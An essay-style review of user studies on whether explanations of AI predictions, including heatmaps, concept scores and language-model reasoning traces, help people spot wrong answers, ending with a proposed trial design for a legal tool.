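The workers in these experiments were laypeople, but specialists can misread explanations too. In 2020, researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they used popular tools for explaining predictions of people's incomes. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the model treat 38-year-olds as unusually likely to earn a lot. Only four of the 11 noticed this fault. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six kinds of problem but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One found the effect of being 38 puzzling, but said it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it.

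The same researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed some of them charts with swapped labels, which made the least important factors appear the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on a chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half misunderstood them completely. This is the clearest evidence for an illusion of understanding. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, so training probably helps.

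Two studies led by Julius Adebayo tested whether explanations help people reject a defective model. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for models that identify dog breeds. They saw each model's predictions, along with heatmaps showing which parts of the photograph influenced each prediction. One model had learned to rely on the background. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended selling it anyway. The testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

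The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model. It added a control group with no explanations and told some participants what kind of flaw to look for. The table gives the median recommendation for the flawed model, from 1 (definitely don't deploy it) to 5 (definitely deploy it).

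| Explanation | No warning | Warned of possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the flawed model. That is fair, although the fall from 4 to 3 suggests that the explanations raised some doubt. Only people who had a warning and also saw scores for named concepts rejected it. Each score tests a concept that somebody has already thought of. A bank's reviewer who suspects that a model relies on postcodes may therefore benefit much more from an explanation than one who is looking for anything odd.

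*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some of these methods may be able to reveal unknown flaws. It proposes a score for how well an explanation distinguishes flawed models from sound ones. But readers can miss information that an explanation contains, as did the testers who saw the odd heatmaps and still recommended the model.

The most worrying result for professional tools comes from a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They gave clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231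 to see predictions alone.

According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The clinicians were working in their own field on familiar diagnoses, so medical knowledge alone evidently wasn't enough for them to recognise a bad model from its explanations.

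### Reading a language model's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used explanations from current kinds of language model. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave them questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

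| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full stated reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Stated reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so on these numbers it helped people a little.

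The differences in the last column could all be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between the first and last rows has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is clearer that no explanation made people good at the task. The best groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often (83%) and the stated reasoning least often (56.5%). But a different model had written those arguments after seeing the answer, so they could hardly describe how the first model had worked. Participants were evidently rating how plausible the explanations were. When they found the stated reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and almost 44% of those accepted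 answers were wrong.

Other recent studies broadly support the finding that explanations increase acceptance. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a single explanation trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. Neither study examined the stated reasoning of models like DeepSeek R1, so they can't show whether reading it makes people accept more wrong answers. The sample in the exam study was too small to settle that question.

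Unlike these participants, a lawyer can often check the answer herself. Among participants who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the full reasoning. People who saw a summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer. A long explanation may distract people from what they already know, but these subgroups were probably small.

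None of these participants saw an attribution graph. The students who tried ELIA did, but their test measured whether they understood the explanations, not whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with explanations that mention the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design of the best-known experiments, which Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. In the first, 81 people with no training in the subject read about psychological phenomena and rated explanations of them. The good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation.

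*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course showed the same pattern. In later experiments by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, the effect didn't depend on longer text or technical jargon. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that experts thought the neuroscience made even good explanations worse, but that participants preferred explanations that contained it.

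Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, report that attempts to replicate this finding and a similar one about brain images had largely failed. The evidence is weaker for brain images, and *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several studies and two reviews that could not confirm their effect. Scurich and Shniderman suggest that prior beliefs matter more. In their experiments, people read about a hypothetical neuroscience study and judged the study and its neuroscience to be sound when the result agreed with what they already believed, and poor when it didn't.

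Feature graphs plausibly have a similar appeal. They look scientific, they describe the inside of something often compared to a brain, and a lawyer who is an expert on contracts is usually a novice at neural networks. Their labels can also restate the answer, as the bad explanations in Weisberg's experiments did. For example, ELIA's explanation of why the model answered Paris included the label "country capitals". Prior beliefs could have an effect too. A loan officer who already distrusts freelancers may find an "unstable income" feature convincing and never ask what activates it.

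But this remains a hypothesis. The participants rated explanations of psychological findings and didn't have to decide whether to act on advice. Someone who finds a graph satisfying might still look up the statute. A graph might also put people off, since ELIA's users found its main graph overwhelming.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Some explanations do reduce misplaced trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people scrutinise language models' answers, cites *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by Vasconcelos and colleagues. This is probably because people often accept an answer to avoid the effort of checking it, so an explanation that makes checking easier can lead them to check.

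A model might approve a car loan and explain that the applicant's monthly payments of $900 and $450 add up to $1,250, which is within her limit of $1,300. A loan officer can see in seconds that the sum should be $1,350. If the model had written only "approve", the officer would have had to go back to the file to catch the error.

The exception in Bansal and colleagues' results may have a similar cause. On book reviews, explanations made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. The researchers suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

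A useful test for each part of a trace is whether it shows the expert something she can check quickly. If the path for the contract question runs from "Dallas" to "Oklahoma", a lawyer will spot the mistake at once, which makes the trace more useful than the answer alone. If it runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "six", every visible step looks right and she still needs the statute to find the error, so a link to the statute would help her more than ten additional features.

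Most features in a graph are harder to check than "Oklahoma". An expert can't tell from her own knowledge whether a feature for "commercial disputes" should have contributed 0.4 or 0.6 to the answer. She can only judge whether the contribution seems reasonable, and the experiments suggest that most people will think it does.

### Remedies

One remedy is to ask experts for their own answer before showing them the model's. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the price of every apartment before they learned there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments. Other differences between the experiments may explain the improvement, but the researchers think people were more likely to notice the odd apartments when they had no formula to read. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues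 likewise reported that interfaces that force people to think before relying on an AI can reduce overreliance.

This remedy suits a doctor who is deciding what to ask a patient, because she can write down a question in a few seconds. It suits a lawyer less well if she is using the tool to avoid an hour of research. She could instead list the facts that ought to matter, such as the place of signing and the type of contract, and compare them with the trace.

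Another remedy is to point out unusual cases, as in the apartment experiment. A tool could warn that a contract has an unusual governing-law clause, or that error nodes supply much more of the influence than in the tool's other scenarios. But the builder has to know what counts as unusual, which the researchers knew because they had designed the odd apartment themselves.

Showing people the case against an answer has had mixed results. In the exam study, people who saw it accepted wrong answers least often, but the difference was within the margin of error. Bansal and colleagues had the AI also explain its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain answers less often, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Doubting an answer doesn't tell a person what the right one is, so the gallbladder path in the preeclampsia case may be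 more useful than a general argument against the answer, because it gives the doctor a specific alternative to consider.

A tool can also show sources and inconsistencies. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues found that both reduced reliance on wrong answers. In the contract scenario, the tool might show the statute, or show that the model gives a different number when the question's wording changes slightly. Both are much easier to produce than a trace.

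Any remedy for misplaced trust can also make people reject good answers. Bo and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that several interventions reduced overreliance on language models without making people better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that made a lawyer reject every answer would eliminate misplaced trust, but it would also make the tool useless to her.

### A trial for one tool

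The builder of a legal tool can run a trial with the lawyers who would use it, since studies of apartments and dog breeds can't settle how lawyers will read its traces. She would choose questions with known answers, include both right and wrong answers from the traced model, and show each answer with its real trace, a trace from another prompt, or no trace. Different lawyers should see the same answer in different versions, so that the hard questions don't all end up in one version.

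The trace borrowed from another question acts as a placebo. It should look as polished as the real trace and come from the same field, perhaps from another question about contracts. The mismatch should be subtle, so that comparing the two traces tests whether the real one contains anything that helps people. If the borrowed trace mentions Illinois next to an answer about Texas, the comparison tests only whether people read the trace at all.

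| Effect on acceptance of wrong answers | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the real trace lowers it | The content of the trace helps lawyers find errors |
| Both traces raise it about equally | The appearance of a trace is persuasive |
| Only the real trace raises it | The real content makes wrong answers more convincing |
| Neither trace changes it | The trace doesn't protect lawyers from errors |

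The trial should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Without a trace, lawyers accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With the trace, they accept 95% and 55%. Suppose also that every question has only two possible verdicts, such as "enforceable" and "unenforceable", so that rejecting an answer always means choosing the opposite one. For 1,000 answers, these invented rates give:

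| | No trace | Real trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 720 | 760 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 200) | 120 | 90 |
| Correct final verdicts | 840 | 850 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 110 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the rise in accuracy from 84% to 85%, but the lawyers now accept 110 wrong answers instead of 80, while rejecting 40 right answers instead of 80. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does less than 40 / 30, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right answer may take a lawyer an hour of needless research, while accepting a wrong one may lead to a missed deadline that loses the client the whole case.

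The share of wrong answers in the trial also affects the result. If half the answers were wrong, as in the exam study, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 75% without the trace and 70% with it. The trace would therefore lower accuracy in that trial, even though it would raise accuracy in an office where the model is right 80% of the time. At these acceptance rates, the trace makes no difference to accuracy when the model is right 75% of the time. People may also become more suspicious when they see many errors, so the trial should use a realistic share of wrong answers if there are enough participants.

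The builder needs about 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 55%. Judgements by the same lawyer tend to be similar, which might raise the number needed to about 260. If each lawyer judges six wrong answers, that means about 44 lawyers per group, or 132 across the three groups. If 80% of the answers are right, each lawyer would also have to judge 24 right ones, so the builder may have to include a larger share of wrong answers and recalculate the overall accuracy afterwards. Telling a real trace from a borrowed one would probably take more lawyers, since the difference is likely to be smaller.

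Any accompanying text should have the same tone in every group. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies both whether a model's reasoning is correct and how confident it sounds, because a confident tone might inflate trust by itself.

The builder can measure the other two harms with little extra work. After the lawyers rate how well they understand the model, she can ask them to predict its answer for Chicago or Houston. If the trace raises their ratings but not the accuracy of their predictions, it has only made them feel they understand. She should also let the lawyers open the statute during the trial, and record how many do. If 70% look it up without a trace and only 45% with one, the tool is replacing a check that works, which she should know before selling it.
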